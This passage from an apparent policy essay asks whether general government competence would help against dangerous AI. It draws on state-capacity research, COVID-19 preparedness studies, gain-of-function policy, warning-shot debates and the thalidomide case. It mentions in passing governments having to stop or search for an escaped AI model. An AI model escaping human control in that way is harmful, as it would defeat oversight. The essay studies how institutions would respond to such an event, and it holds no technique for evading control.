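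*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* assumes that governments will handle AI about as well as they usually handle crises. It concludes that the subject is so complicated that policy can do nothing to make general AI safe unless governments become far more competent. The post also says that people who worry about AI are almost certainly too worried, so someone can have a low opinion of governments without predicting disaster. However, the average response to past crises is a poor guide if AI is unlike them.

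### Compressed decades

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that governments may have to act much faster than a pandemic requires. They think AI systems that can do research might produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. If the twentieth century had run at ten times its actual speed, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would have shrunk to about eight months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours.

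If technology advanced much faster, elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would not speed up to match. Many good procedures are slow on purpose, so an institution that follows them carefully could fall behind because it is well run by today's standards. A twelve-week public consultation, for example, gives people a reasonable chance to comment on a new regulation. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, more than two years' worth of change at the present pace would happen before the consultation closed.

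The forecast is disputable because experiments, factories and safety trials take time even when ideas are plentiful. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society over decades, would reject it. The argument also supports one kind of general competence, the ability to learn quickly. If a dozen unfamiliar technologies arrive within ten years, nobody can write a good plan for each, and an institution with this ability will be more useful than one with a detailed plan for the wrong technology. Competence at doing familiar things carefully would lose its value.

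AI might speed up institutions as well. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob argue for speeding up the development of AI applications that would help society through a dangerous period. These include tools for forecasting and weighing evidence, for reaching and verifying agreements, and for addressing particular risks. A reliable system that could read all the relevant law on cloud computing in a few minutes would remove one of the difficulties on the night of the rented computers.

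Krakovna had raised a similar hope in 2020, that rapid change would help produce more competent institutions or replace those that could not adapt. She thought it equally possible that old institutions would fail before better ones had formed. For AI to help in time, it must become good enough to improve government before it becomes dangerous, and officials need enough time in between to adopt it. An ordinary procurement process will be fast enough if that interval is ten years, but if it is one year, most of the benefit will go to institutions that were already using the previous generation of tools.

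Vaintrob warned in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US government was falling behind the private sector in using AI, and that this could leave it unable to manage the technology's risks. The US Government Accountability Office, however, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that the number of AI uses at the agencies it reviewed had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

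These counts do not measure whether the agencies made better decisions. In Britain, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot, in late 2024. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that the officials estimated it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade also evaluated Copilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. Both trials used models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence of what the best current tools could do. But departments that adopt better models would still have the same old computer systems and security rules.

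A government that buys software sensibly and updates its rules promptly will get useful tools sooner. The reply that AI tools can help therefore gives some support to general reform, provided the reform starts well before the tools are needed. The tools will do little for a government whose ordinary administration is too weak to adopt them.

### Soares on warning shots

Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a greater danger of the same kind is real. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, doubts that governments would respond well to one. He based his argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted under the name So8res (2022), on gain-of-function research, laboratory work that can make pathogens more dangerous.

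In early 2021 Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. He thought this should be far easier than improving AI policy. Biological laboratories often depend on public money, and he saw no economic force behind gain-of-function research beyond a handful of scientists who found it interesting. Rapid AI development, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. COVID-19 had also just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares argued that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after such a pandemic, they would not coordinate on AI. By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

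Soares considered two reasons for hope. One is that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he said he did not really understand. The other is that the reformers were young and new to pandemic policy, and would have more influence twenty years later. He had some sympathy for this second argument but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. He wanted anyone relying on it to explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

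Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI risk, replied under Soares's post that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one, so the failure over COVID-19 was only one example. He put the chance of sane government action on AI at perhaps 10%. He asked for research into historical cases that most resembled AI risk and in which governments had responded well, and suggested the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons.

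Other commenters added the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. One recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, and industry found substitutes for CFCs. Advanced AI is immensely profitable, so these successes are weak evidence that governments could restrain it. The biological weapons treaty is also a weak example, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons are more encouraging because many states had strong reasons to want them, though the superpowers also had strong reasons to stop those states and the leverage to do it.

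Another objection was that governments may not have seen the pandemic as a warning about laboratories, because the official view was that the virus came from animals. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which protect people wherever a virus comes from. He added that it is a small step from a virus that may have leaked to one that certainly did. He argued that a government that cannot take that step is even less likely to take the much larger one from an early AI accident to the conclusion that a superintelligent system would be a catastrophe.

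Bensinger's reply weakens the excuse that officials lacked information, but it does not fully rebut Kokotajlo. As another commenter under Soares's post noted, failure at a task that seems easy is evidence of likely failure at one that seems hard, but it falls far short of showing that policy cannot succeed.

Some readers thought Soares was looking at the wrong institution. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, hoped that a warning shot would change how AI companies behaved, since some of them already took the risk seriously. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%. He gave an 80% chance that people would respond to one by putting much more effort into safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplied together, his estimates give a less than 6% chance of success by this route. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, put the chance of a warning shot at 75%. He gave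 a 50% chance that people concerned about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to get it adopted, and a 5% chance that it would then avert an otherwise certain disaster. His estimates multiply to about 0.7%.

Both men described their estimates as quick guesses, but Lifland's is still useful because it separates the chance of having influence from the chance of having something worthwhile to propose. He gives by far the lowest probability to the plan working once someone has carried it out. A government that responds promptly to a warning shot gains little if nobody can tell it what would work.

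### Gain-of-function policy since the pandemic

Policy has changed since Soares wrote in 2022. The United States had already paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department introduced case-by-case review of risky proposals. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader oversight policy for federally funded research, which was to take effect a year later.

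On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also called for a suspension of federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

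The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, told grant holders to check their own projects, and by the summer of 2025 it had moved to suspend dozens of them. Scientists complained that they could not tell exactly which work the order covered. The deadline for a replacement policy passed in September 2025 without one.

The order is more than "approximately nothing", and if the inaction of 2022 counts as evidence, so does the order. But it came five years after the pandemic began and controls only one country's public money, so it falls far short of the global ban Soares had in mind. It is also weak evidence about administrative competence, because a widespread belief in Trump's party that the virus had escaped from a laboratory probably did more to bring it about.

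The difficulty of carrying out a research suspension supports the argument that new technologies demand technical judgement. A president can order a category of research suspended, but people who understand the research must then decide which projects the order covers. An order to suspend "dangerous AI training" would raise the same problem, and the government would have fewer specialists to solve it.

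How much anyone should learn from this episode depends on how closely they think the two tasks are related. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a government could handle AI well. They also think it would have a 60% chance of curbing gain-of-function research if it could handle AI well, and a 10% chance if it could not. By Bayes' rule, if the government doesn't curb the research, they should lower their 50% estimate to 31%. If it does, they should raise it to 86%.

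Kokotajlo's objection is, in effect, that the two probabilities are closer together. If they are 30% and 20%, inaction lowers the chance only to 47% and action raises it only to 60%. Since the American order falls between action and inaction, it should barely change most people's estimates. The AI incidents of 2026 are a more direct test of how governments respond to warnings about AI.

### Improving institutions that cause the danger

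Governments have sometimes taken a scientific warning seriously and made the danger greater. A comment under Soares's post gives the example of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that an atomic bomb was feasible and convinced the US government with Albert Einstein's help. Governments then raced to build the bomb instead of agreeing to ban it. The wartime American programme was a great feat of organisation, and a less capable state would have been slower.

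In *Disentangling “Improving Institutional Decision-Making”*, Lizka Vaintrob (2021) separates two kinds of reform with this problem in mind. In value-neutral work, such as developing a forecasting tool that anyone can use, reformers neither try to change institutions' aims nor choose institutions for their aims. In value-oriented work, they either improve decisions only at institutions whose aims already serve the public good, or try to bring other institutions' aims closer to the public good.

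Vaintrob suggests that an institution's benefit to the world is roughly its value alignment multiplied by its decision quality and by other factors, such as its power. Value alignment measures how far the institution's aims serve general wellbeing, and is negative if those aims are harmful. In an invented example, a regulator has an alignment of 0.5, a decision quality of 0.4 and a power of 1, so its benefit is 0.2. An AI developer has the same decision quality and five times the power, but its aims are mildly harmful, at −0.2, so its benefit is −0.4. If a new tool raises the decision quality of both to 0.6, the regulator's benefit rises by 0.1 and the developer's falls by 0.2. The world is then worse off, although both institutions have improved by their own standards.

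Vaintrob considers three reasons why value-neutral work might still be good. Most institutions may have fairly benign aims, better decisions may tend to improve those aims, and institutions that want to do good might adopt new tools first. She finds the first reason plausible but worries that a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the rest. She sees no clear argument that better decisions lead to better aims, and she knows of efficient organisations that did great harm and well-meaning ones that were slow to change. She concludes that reformers should choose their institutions carefully or improve aims and decisions together.

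Linch Zhang, who supervised Vaintrob's essay, was more pessimistic in a discussion under *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a post that recommends improving institutional decisions as promising for both the near and the distant future. He argued that if a well-run government is at best mildly beneficial for the long term and most other institutions are harmful, then improving institutions indiscriminately resembles speeding up economic growth or technological progress. Because almost all existential risk comes from human activity, he started by assuming that such a general speed-up is about as likely to do harm as good, and the evidence he had seen made him lean towards harm. He was more optimistic about work that targets particular institutions or tries to change their aims.

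Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project, which studies how to improve powerful organisations, accepted part of Zhang's objection, agreeing that any institution could use a better technique to pursue its aims, good or bad. His project examined institutions one at a time and asked what would lead each to do more good. This approach answers the objection by giving up the general programme Zhang was attacking, and it requires the reformer to know a great deal about each institution.

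In his comments on Vaintrob's essay, Moss defended general tools more directly. He argued that professional networks are so separate that a tool free to everyone may spread mainly among well-intentioned people. He thought something like this was happening with Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Vaintrob called this a good point that she had not considered. His argument probably applies better to a little-known forecasting website than to a commercial AI system that any company can buy.

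Moss also thought that Vaintrob's diagrams gave decision quality too much weight. Denmark's government may make better decisions than the US government, but US decisions matter more because the country has more resources. For AI risks, this suggests that reformers should care less about raising the average quality of government than about a few states and companies that can affect how the technology develops.

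Another commenter on Vaintrob's essay observed that catastrophic risks are usually side effects of what an institution is trying to do. A company that wants to make money also needs its customers to stay alive, so better decisions should lead it to avoid a catastrophe. This is convincing where the danger comes from a mistake, such as a manager ignoring a failed safety test, but less so where companies or states are racing. Even a developer that estimates the risk correctly may go ahead, because it would keep most of the profit while everyone else bore most of the risk, or because it expects a rival to take the same risk.

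The objection therefore applies most strongly to reforms that reach all large organisations. Improving a safety regulator is unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous model faster, but a method that makes every large organisation more effective will also help the developers. Supporters of general competence can avoid much of the problem by choosing which institutions to improve, but such targeted reforms are less general than the argument from ignorance recommends.

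### Multiplying the steps

The objections about knowledge and speed concern different steps of the same response. Suppose that success against a dangerous model requires a government to detect it, understand it well enough to choose the right response, and act in time. Let the chance of detection be 0.8, the chance of adequate understanding 0.1 and the chance of timely action 0.5, each conditional on the steps before it. These numbers are invented. The chance of success is

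0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4%.

A general reform, such as a faster procedure for approving emergency orders, raises the chance of timely action to 0.6. The chance of success then rises from 4% to 4.8%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. If the government has already hired enough specialists to raise understanding to 0.8, the same reform raises the chance of success from 32% to 38.4%, a gain of 6.4 points, which is eight times as large.

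The reform increases the chance of success by a fifth in both cases, but this adds very little when the chance was very low to begin with. General and specific preparation are complements here, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

With the example's original numbers, raising understanding by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to the chance of success, while raising timely action by one point adds 0.08. Improving specialist knowledge first is therefore better, unless it costs more than five times as much per point. A country with excellent engineers but a cabinet that cannot make decisions would gain more from improving timely action first.

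The calculation leaves out the possibility that general reform improves more than one step. If reform also helps the civil service recruit better staff, it might raise the probability of understanding from 0.1 to 0.15, as well as that of timely action from 0.5 to 0.6. The probability of success would then rise from 4% to 7.2%. This gain of 3.2 percentage points is four times the gain from faster action alone.

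## Comparisons across countries and agencies

One reform can improve several steps of a response at once if a government's abilities rise and fall together. A state that collects taxes well would then probably also be good at hiring engineers and enforcing orders. If those abilities vary separately, a country's reputation for good government is a poor guide to how well the office that has to act would perform. Political scientists have found support for both views, depending on whether they compare countries or agencies.

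### One score for a whole state

Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), produced one of the most comprehensive measures of state capacity. They limit the concept to the core functions of a modern state: defending the territory, keeping order, running the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They leave out results such as literacy or infant mortality, partly because a government may be able to improve these and choose not to. By their definition, a state can therefore have high capacity and still ignore a danger.

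Nobody can observe capacity directly. High tax revenue may reflect good administration, but it may also reflect voters' taste for public services. Hanson and Sigman therefore combined 21 indicators, including tax revenue as a share of the economy, how often a country holds a census, how much of its territory the government controls, and experts' ratings of its officials. They treated each indicator as an imperfect sign of an unobserved, or latent, variable. With a single latent variable, their model is

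x = c + λy + ε,

where x is a country's value on one indicator in one year and y is its capacity in that year. The number λ measures how strongly the indicator moves with capacity, c is a constant for that indicator, and ε is everything else that affects it.

A computer searches for the capacity scores and values of λ that together best fit the 94,135 data points from 1960 to 2015. If impartial officials, good statistics and frequent censuses tend to occur in the same countries, the method gives those indicators a lot of weight. It gives little weight to an indicator that is unrelated to the others, so an odd value on that indicator barely changes a country's score. The method also works when data are missing, which matters because half of the yearly country records contain at most 12 of the 21 indicators.

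Hanson and Sigman expected to find three kinds of capacity, in raising revenue, using force and administering. They tried models with one, two and three latent variables, but only the one-variable model reliably produced a stable result. They concluded that the three kinds are distinct as ideas but hard to separate in practice, since armies need taxes and tax collectors need records and enforcement. The main anomaly was the number of police officers, which had almost no correlation with the overall score (0.03), perhaps because weak states hire more police to deal with disorder.

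This is the best statistical support for treating general competence as one thing, but it has weaknesses. Several of the indicators are expert ratings, and an expert who knows that a country is rich and orderly may rate it highly on everything. Hanson and Sigman acknowledge this problem with one of their ratings of bureaucratic quality. Their score also has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per person, so the two measures share about 62% of their variation (0.79 squared). A study that finds high-capacity states handle a crisis better therefore needs to rule out income as the explanation.

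Hanson and Sigman tested whether their capacity score predicts anything that wealth alone does not. One test used an experiment by Chong and colleagues, who sent ten letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the postal services to return them as undeliverable. About 60% came back, after an average of 228 days. At the same level of income, countries that scored one point higher (roughly one standard deviation) returned about 21 percentage points more of their letters, and did so about 69 days sooner.

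Hanson and Sigman also tested whether capacity in 1960 predicted conditions half a century later. A country that scored one point higher in 1960 had about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2010, after adjusting for its initial income, level of democracy and tax revenue. The score therefore measures a lasting ability to do many kinds of work, including work they did not use to construct it. But returning letters and keeping infants alive are familiar tasks that states had decades to get better at. The tests show that competence carries over between ordinary problems, which is the easiest kind of transfer.

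### Strong offices in weak states

National scores look less informative once researchers compare agencies within a country. In *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem*, Gingerich (2012) surveyed 2,858 public employees in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile, three countries with very different reputations for good administration. They worked in 30 agencies, from central banks and tax services to land reform institutes. Gingerich found that agencies within one country often differed more than the three countries' public sectors did overall. A country's reputation also did little to predict how its agencies would compare with those doing the same job in the other two countries.

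Brazil is the most thoroughly measured case. *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State* (Bersch, Praca and Taylor 2017) used records on more than 326,000 civil servants to score federal agencies on capacity, on autonomy from politics and on how far one party dominated their staff. According to the slides for Taylor's talk *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, an agency scores well on capacity if many of its staff belong to core or expert careers, stay for a long time and earn good salaries. It scores well on autonomy if few of its employees and appointees are party members.

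The three scores were weakly correlated among the 95 agencies the team considered most significant. An agency could have excellent specialists but little protection from politicians, or the reverse. Hanson and Sigman could not separate the dimensions of capacity across countries, but the Brazilian team could distinguish capacity from autonomy within one state. These results are compatible because the teams measured different things, and because agencies that share a treasury and a legal system can still differ in their staff and politics.

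Taylor also compared the scores with the number of stories about corruption in each agency in the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* over the decade from 2002. Low capacity, low autonomy and strong party dominance were each associated with more reported corruption. Press coverage is a rough measure of corruption, since reporters pay more attention to some agencies than to others. The capacity score measures features of careers and pay that ought to make an agency effective, but the study does not show how well each agency did its particular job.

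The sociologist Erin McDonnell spent almost two years doing fieldwork in Ghana, according to *On the Ground in Ghana*, a profile by her university, Notre Dame. She was looking for effective offices in a state with a weak reputation and identified four: the central bank's monetary policy research group, a research group in the finance ministry, the commercial courts and a branch of the National Communications Authority. Her book *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020) examines how such organisations succeed when the institutions around them are weak. The Kellogg Institute, where she is a fellow, lists briefer comparison cases from the nineteenth-century United States, early twentieth-century China, Kenya and Nigeria.

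These offices all deliberately made sure that several people had the same skills and information, which would look wasteful in an American agency with neatly divided jobs. McDonnell argues that this duplication kept work going when staff faced health problems and social demands that officials in richer countries seldom face. She compares it to the backup systems that engineers build into spacecraft. Overlapping skills might also help an office cope with a danger that does not fit its usual division of work, though her cases do not test this.

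The Ghanaian offices are encouraging for people worried about dangerous AI, because they suggest that a country could build a good technical unit without first reforming its whole civil service. But McDonnell chose her cases because they had succeeded, so they cannot show how often attempts to build such offices fail. All four did specialised work that they could practise. A court or a research group can also do much of its work without help from weaker departments, but a unit that had to shut down a data centre would need the police, the courts and perhaps the electricity company.

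An invented example shows how both kinds of finding can be true. Suppose agencies' competence scores average 70 out of 100 in one country and 60 in another, and are normally distributed in each with a standard deviation of 15. The first country is better governed, but if one agency is drawn at random from each, the second country's agency will be the better one about a third of the time. When agencies vary this much, we should expect that a government may be good at one task and bad at an easier one, as Kokotajlo remarked.

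General reform can even weaken a specialist office. Rich (2023) shows in *Outsourcing Bureaucracy to Evade Accountability* that rules meant to curb corruption can make it harder for directors to recruit experts and spend their budgets. Officials sometimes respond by moving work outside the civil service, where the rules don't apply. Bersch and Francis Fukuyama reached a related conclusion from surveys of Brazilian officials. According to Stanford CDDRL's summary, *Two Faces of Autonomy*, reformers should be wary of giving all agencies the same amount of freedom, and should look first at what each agency is able to do. For example, a government-wide hiring reform designed for clerks may make it harder for a ministry to recruit AI engineers quickly.

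### Deaths in natural disasters

Earthquakes and floods are a useful baseline for judging the effect of competence, since governments have dealt with them for centuries. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn examined how annual disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 were related to each country's income, geography and institutions.

Kahn found that fewer people died from disasters in rich countries than in poor ones, even though rich countries did not have fewer disasters. He estimated that if a country of 100 million people raised its income per person from $2,000 to $14,000, it would have about 764 fewer disaster deaths a year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. In the period Kahn studied, 14 major earthquakes in India killed 32,117 people, or about 2,300 per earthquake, while 18 in the United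 States killed 143, or about 8 per earthquake, although earthquakes also differ in strength and in how many people live nearby.

Income and institutional quality are so closely linked that their effects cannot be cleanly separated in a sample of 73 countries. Kahn's result also does not show how good institutions save lives. Much of the effect probably comes from measures such as building codes, flood defences and warning systems, which prepare countries for specific, known hazards. This fits the claim that competent governments prepare earlier, but only for dangers they have already met.

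Specific preparation can also save lives before a country becomes rich or well governed. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and another in 1991 killed about 140,000. The country then extended its network of shelters, volunteers and storm warnings, and Cyclone Sidr in 2007 killed about 3,400. The storms differed, and Bangladesh had grown somewhat richer, but it was still poor by international standards. It had learned from repeated disasters, which may not be possible with a novel risk.

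### The Global Health Security Index

COVID-19 is the closest thing to a large test of whether institutional competence transfers to new risks, because a new virus reached almost every country within a few months. Researchers also had an existing measure of each country's preparedness. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on catastrophic threats, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security (GHS) Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit.

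The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 140 questions. The questions covered preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and each country's general risk environment. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand was 35th with 54.0.

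Within a year, the United States and Britain had some of the highest reported death rates among rich countries, and New Zealand had one of the lowest. The index relied on published information, so a country could earn points for a plan that its leaders later ignored or one that did not suit the virus, such as Britain's main plan, which was for influenza.

Early systematic comparisons also cast doubt on the index. *The Global Health Security Index Is Not Predictive of Coronavirus Pandemic Responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores of 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with measures such as cases, deaths and testing. The scores were a poor guide to performance. *Rethinking Pandemic Preparation* (Aitken, Chin and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores had more reported cases and deaths.

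Both studies used figures from the first months of the pandemic. The virus had reached well-connected rich countries early, and those countries were also the most likely to notice it. This may explain why the results, taken at face value, suggest that preparation was useless or even harmful.

### How reporting and age can reverse the result

A well-prepared country can look worse because it tests more people and certifies more deaths. Differences in record keeping between countries could be large. The COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators (2022) estimated that the pandemic caused 18.2 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, of which governments reported 5.9 million. They estimated excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. These include people who were never tested and people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full.

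Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and countries with high scores on the index tend to have older populations. Two hypothetical countries of ten million people each illustrate both problems. Country A is well prepared and has an old population, while Country B is poorly prepared and has a young one.

| | Country A | Country B |
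|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Actual excess deaths | 18,000 | 13,000 |
| Share of those deaths reported | 90% | 20% |
| Reported deaths | 16,200 | 2,600 |
| Deaths expected from age alone | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Excess deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.33 |

A seems to have done more than six times as badly as B when measured by reported deaths, and about 40% worse when measured by excess deaths.

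The next step is to calculate how many people would have died in each country if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country. Suppose those rates are 1% for people over 65 and 0.05% for everyone else. The expected deaths would then be 20,000 among older people and 4,000 among the rest in A, and 5,000 and 4,750 in B. A had a quarter fewer deaths than expected and B had a third more, so A did much better once the ages of the two populations are taken into account.

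Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made this kind of adjustment with real data in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a Predictor of COVID-19 Excess Mortality*. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected from its age structure, then compared that ratio with the country's GHS score, adjusting for income. Countries with higher scores had lower ratios (coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08), which reversed the early result.

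This is the most careful evidence that preparation helped, but it depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Many countries do not register deaths reliably, so researchers must estimate them. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. The institute had reports of deaths from all causes for only 74 countries and territories and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. If the model predicts more deaths in countries with weak health systems, it could create some of the association that the team found. The team did not find the association when it used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Several members of the team had helped to produce the index.

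Ledesma and colleagues reported in 2024 that countries with higher GHS scores recorded a larger share of their infections and deaths. This finding supports the explanation for the early results and also shows a benefit of preparation, since a government that can count its cases knows sooner what it is facing.

### Trust and effective government

The GHS Index mostly measures readiness for disease outbreaks, so even a firm link between higher scores and fewer deaths would be weak evidence about general competence. *Covid-19 Mortality Is Negatively Associated with Test Number and Government Effectiveness* (Liang, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) used a broader measure of government to compare 169 countries early in the pandemic. Countries with higher scores for government effectiveness in the World Bank's governance indicators had slightly fewer deaths per 100 confirmed cases, even after adjusting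 for testing, hospital beds and the share of old people. But a country that finds more of its mild cases will have fewer deaths per case even if just as many people die, and adjusting for the number of tests may not fully remove that problem.

*Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, is the largest study of this kind. It covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates of all infections, including undetected ones, and analyzed infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died. Age alone accounted for about 47% of the variation between countries in the share who died, and income per person for about 3%. Preparedness indices, including the GHS Index, had no meaningful association with either outcome.

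Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, there would have been an estimated 13% fewer infections worldwide. For trust between people, the estimated reduction was 40%. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot establish.

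The *Lancet* team and Ledesma and colleagues both corrected for under-reporting and age, yet they disagree about the GHS Index. Part of the reason may be that the *Lancet* team analyzed infections and the share of infected people who died separately. If preparation reduced each by 10%, total deaths would fall by 19%, but each effect alone might be too small to detect among so many other differences between countries. The two teams also used different statistical models, so we can't be sure that separating the outcomes explains the disagreement.

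Ledesma and colleagues also analysed the parts of the index separately. The risk environment, which includes political stability, infrastructure and social resilience, had the strongest association (−0.30). The coefficients were −0.19 for the capacity to respond quickly and −0.09 for the capacity to detect outbreaks. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but it fits the *Lancet* finding that broad features of a society mattered at least as much as specialised health preparations.

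This gives those who favour general reform some encouragement, but it is limited for AI, because trust helped in the pandemic largely by affecting whether millions of people stayed at home, wore masks and accepted vaccines. Stopping a model running on rented computers would require cooperation from a few companies and officials, so public trust would matter less. It would matter more if the government had to ask people to stop using a popular AI service or put up with a long internet outage.

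### Few countries and a familiar kind of virus

There are fewer than 200 countries, and they are not independent. Neighbours share travel routes, climate, age structure and often political history, so the virus tended to reach them at about the same time and they copied one another's policies. If the countries in a comparison provide only a quarter as much independent information as their number implies, the margins of error should be twice as wide. For Ledesma and colleagues' main result, the interval would then run from −0.48 to 0.06, which includes zero.

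The effects of wealth and geography are hard to remove from any of these comparisons. New Zealand and Taiwan could control their borders more easily than Belgium could, whatever the quality of their civil services. Rich countries bought vaccines earlier. An analyst can adjust for income, but capable states are often rich because they are capable, so the adjustment may hide some of the benefit of good government.

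The best general measure of capacity also ends before the pandemic. The *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, as distributed by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, covers the years up to 2015. Using it to study the pandemic means assuming that a state had not changed much in five years. That is usually safe, since countries with high scores in 1975 mostly still had them in 2015. But an analyst cannot infer from a score that hardly changes how a particular cabinet behaved in March 2020. Hanson and Sigman's distinction between what a state can do and what its leaders decide to do also matters here, because death rates reflect both.

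The virus was also partly familiar. Through research on SARS and MERS, a related disease, scientists had already studied the protein that most vaccines would target. Chinese researchers published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and a laboratory in Berlin designed a test within days. Every government could use that knowledge, whether or not it was well run, and nearly all of them already had a health ministry and laws on infectious disease. Their results in the pandemic therefore reflect how well they handled a new virus from a known family. A government searching for an escaped AI model would have no such shared test, and it might have no department responsible for the search.

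## Case histories of governments facing something new

Histories of single cases can show which officials understood a danger, how early, and whether they could act on it. Average death rates across many countries show little of what happened inside any one government. In a comment on So8res's post about warning shots, Michael Townsend wrote that he suspected a government's competence in a given field is fairly arbitrary. He thought asking what makes governments more or less competent in general would be more useful than looking for past dangers that resemble AI.

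Six cases are documented well enough for a rough comparison. It covers how capable each government was overall, what specialists knew about the danger, where they worked, how much time there was to act, and what decided the outcome.

### Thalidomide

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sleeping pill, and many women took it for morning sickness. On 12 September 1960 the drug's American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, to approve it. According to the historian Warsh (2018), the application contained glowing reports from Europe and looked routine, so the FDA gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey.

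The law favoured the company. It had required firms to test drugs for safety since 1938, but the FDA had to show that a drug was unsafe. In an account published by The Independent, Kelsey recalled that a drug won approval automatically if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, even if officials had forgotten the date. The agency had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey worked on the file with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. Each belonged to a different department, and she admitted they were "not much of a team".

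The three found the application incomplete in many respects. An incomplete application did not count as filed, so a new 60-day period began each time Merrell sent more material. Kelsey could therefore keep the drug off the market without proving it was dangerous. In early 1961 she read a report from Britain that long-term users had suffered nerve damage, and by May she was asking about pregnancy. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reproduces her memo of 26 September 1961, in which she told Merrell's representative she worried the drug might affect the fetus. He wanted a decision in time to have the drug on sale by Christmas.

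In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its manufacturer, Grünenthal, took it off the market. Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States in March 1962. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The FDA found 17 in the United States, where Merrell had already given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials.

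Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* calls it "a stroke of luck" that Kelsey received the file. She was unusually well suited to review it. During the Second World War she had studied how pregnant rabbits and their fetuses process quinine, so she knew that a drug adults tolerate can affect a fetus differently. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, also criticised Merrell's claims. A reviewer with less experience and less expert help might have let the 60 days run out.

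The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives more credit to the agency. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that Kelsey was not the only rigorous and tenacious official at the FDA. A review of the book on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, highlights this point. Warsh likewise describes her as one of a new wave of specialised officials.

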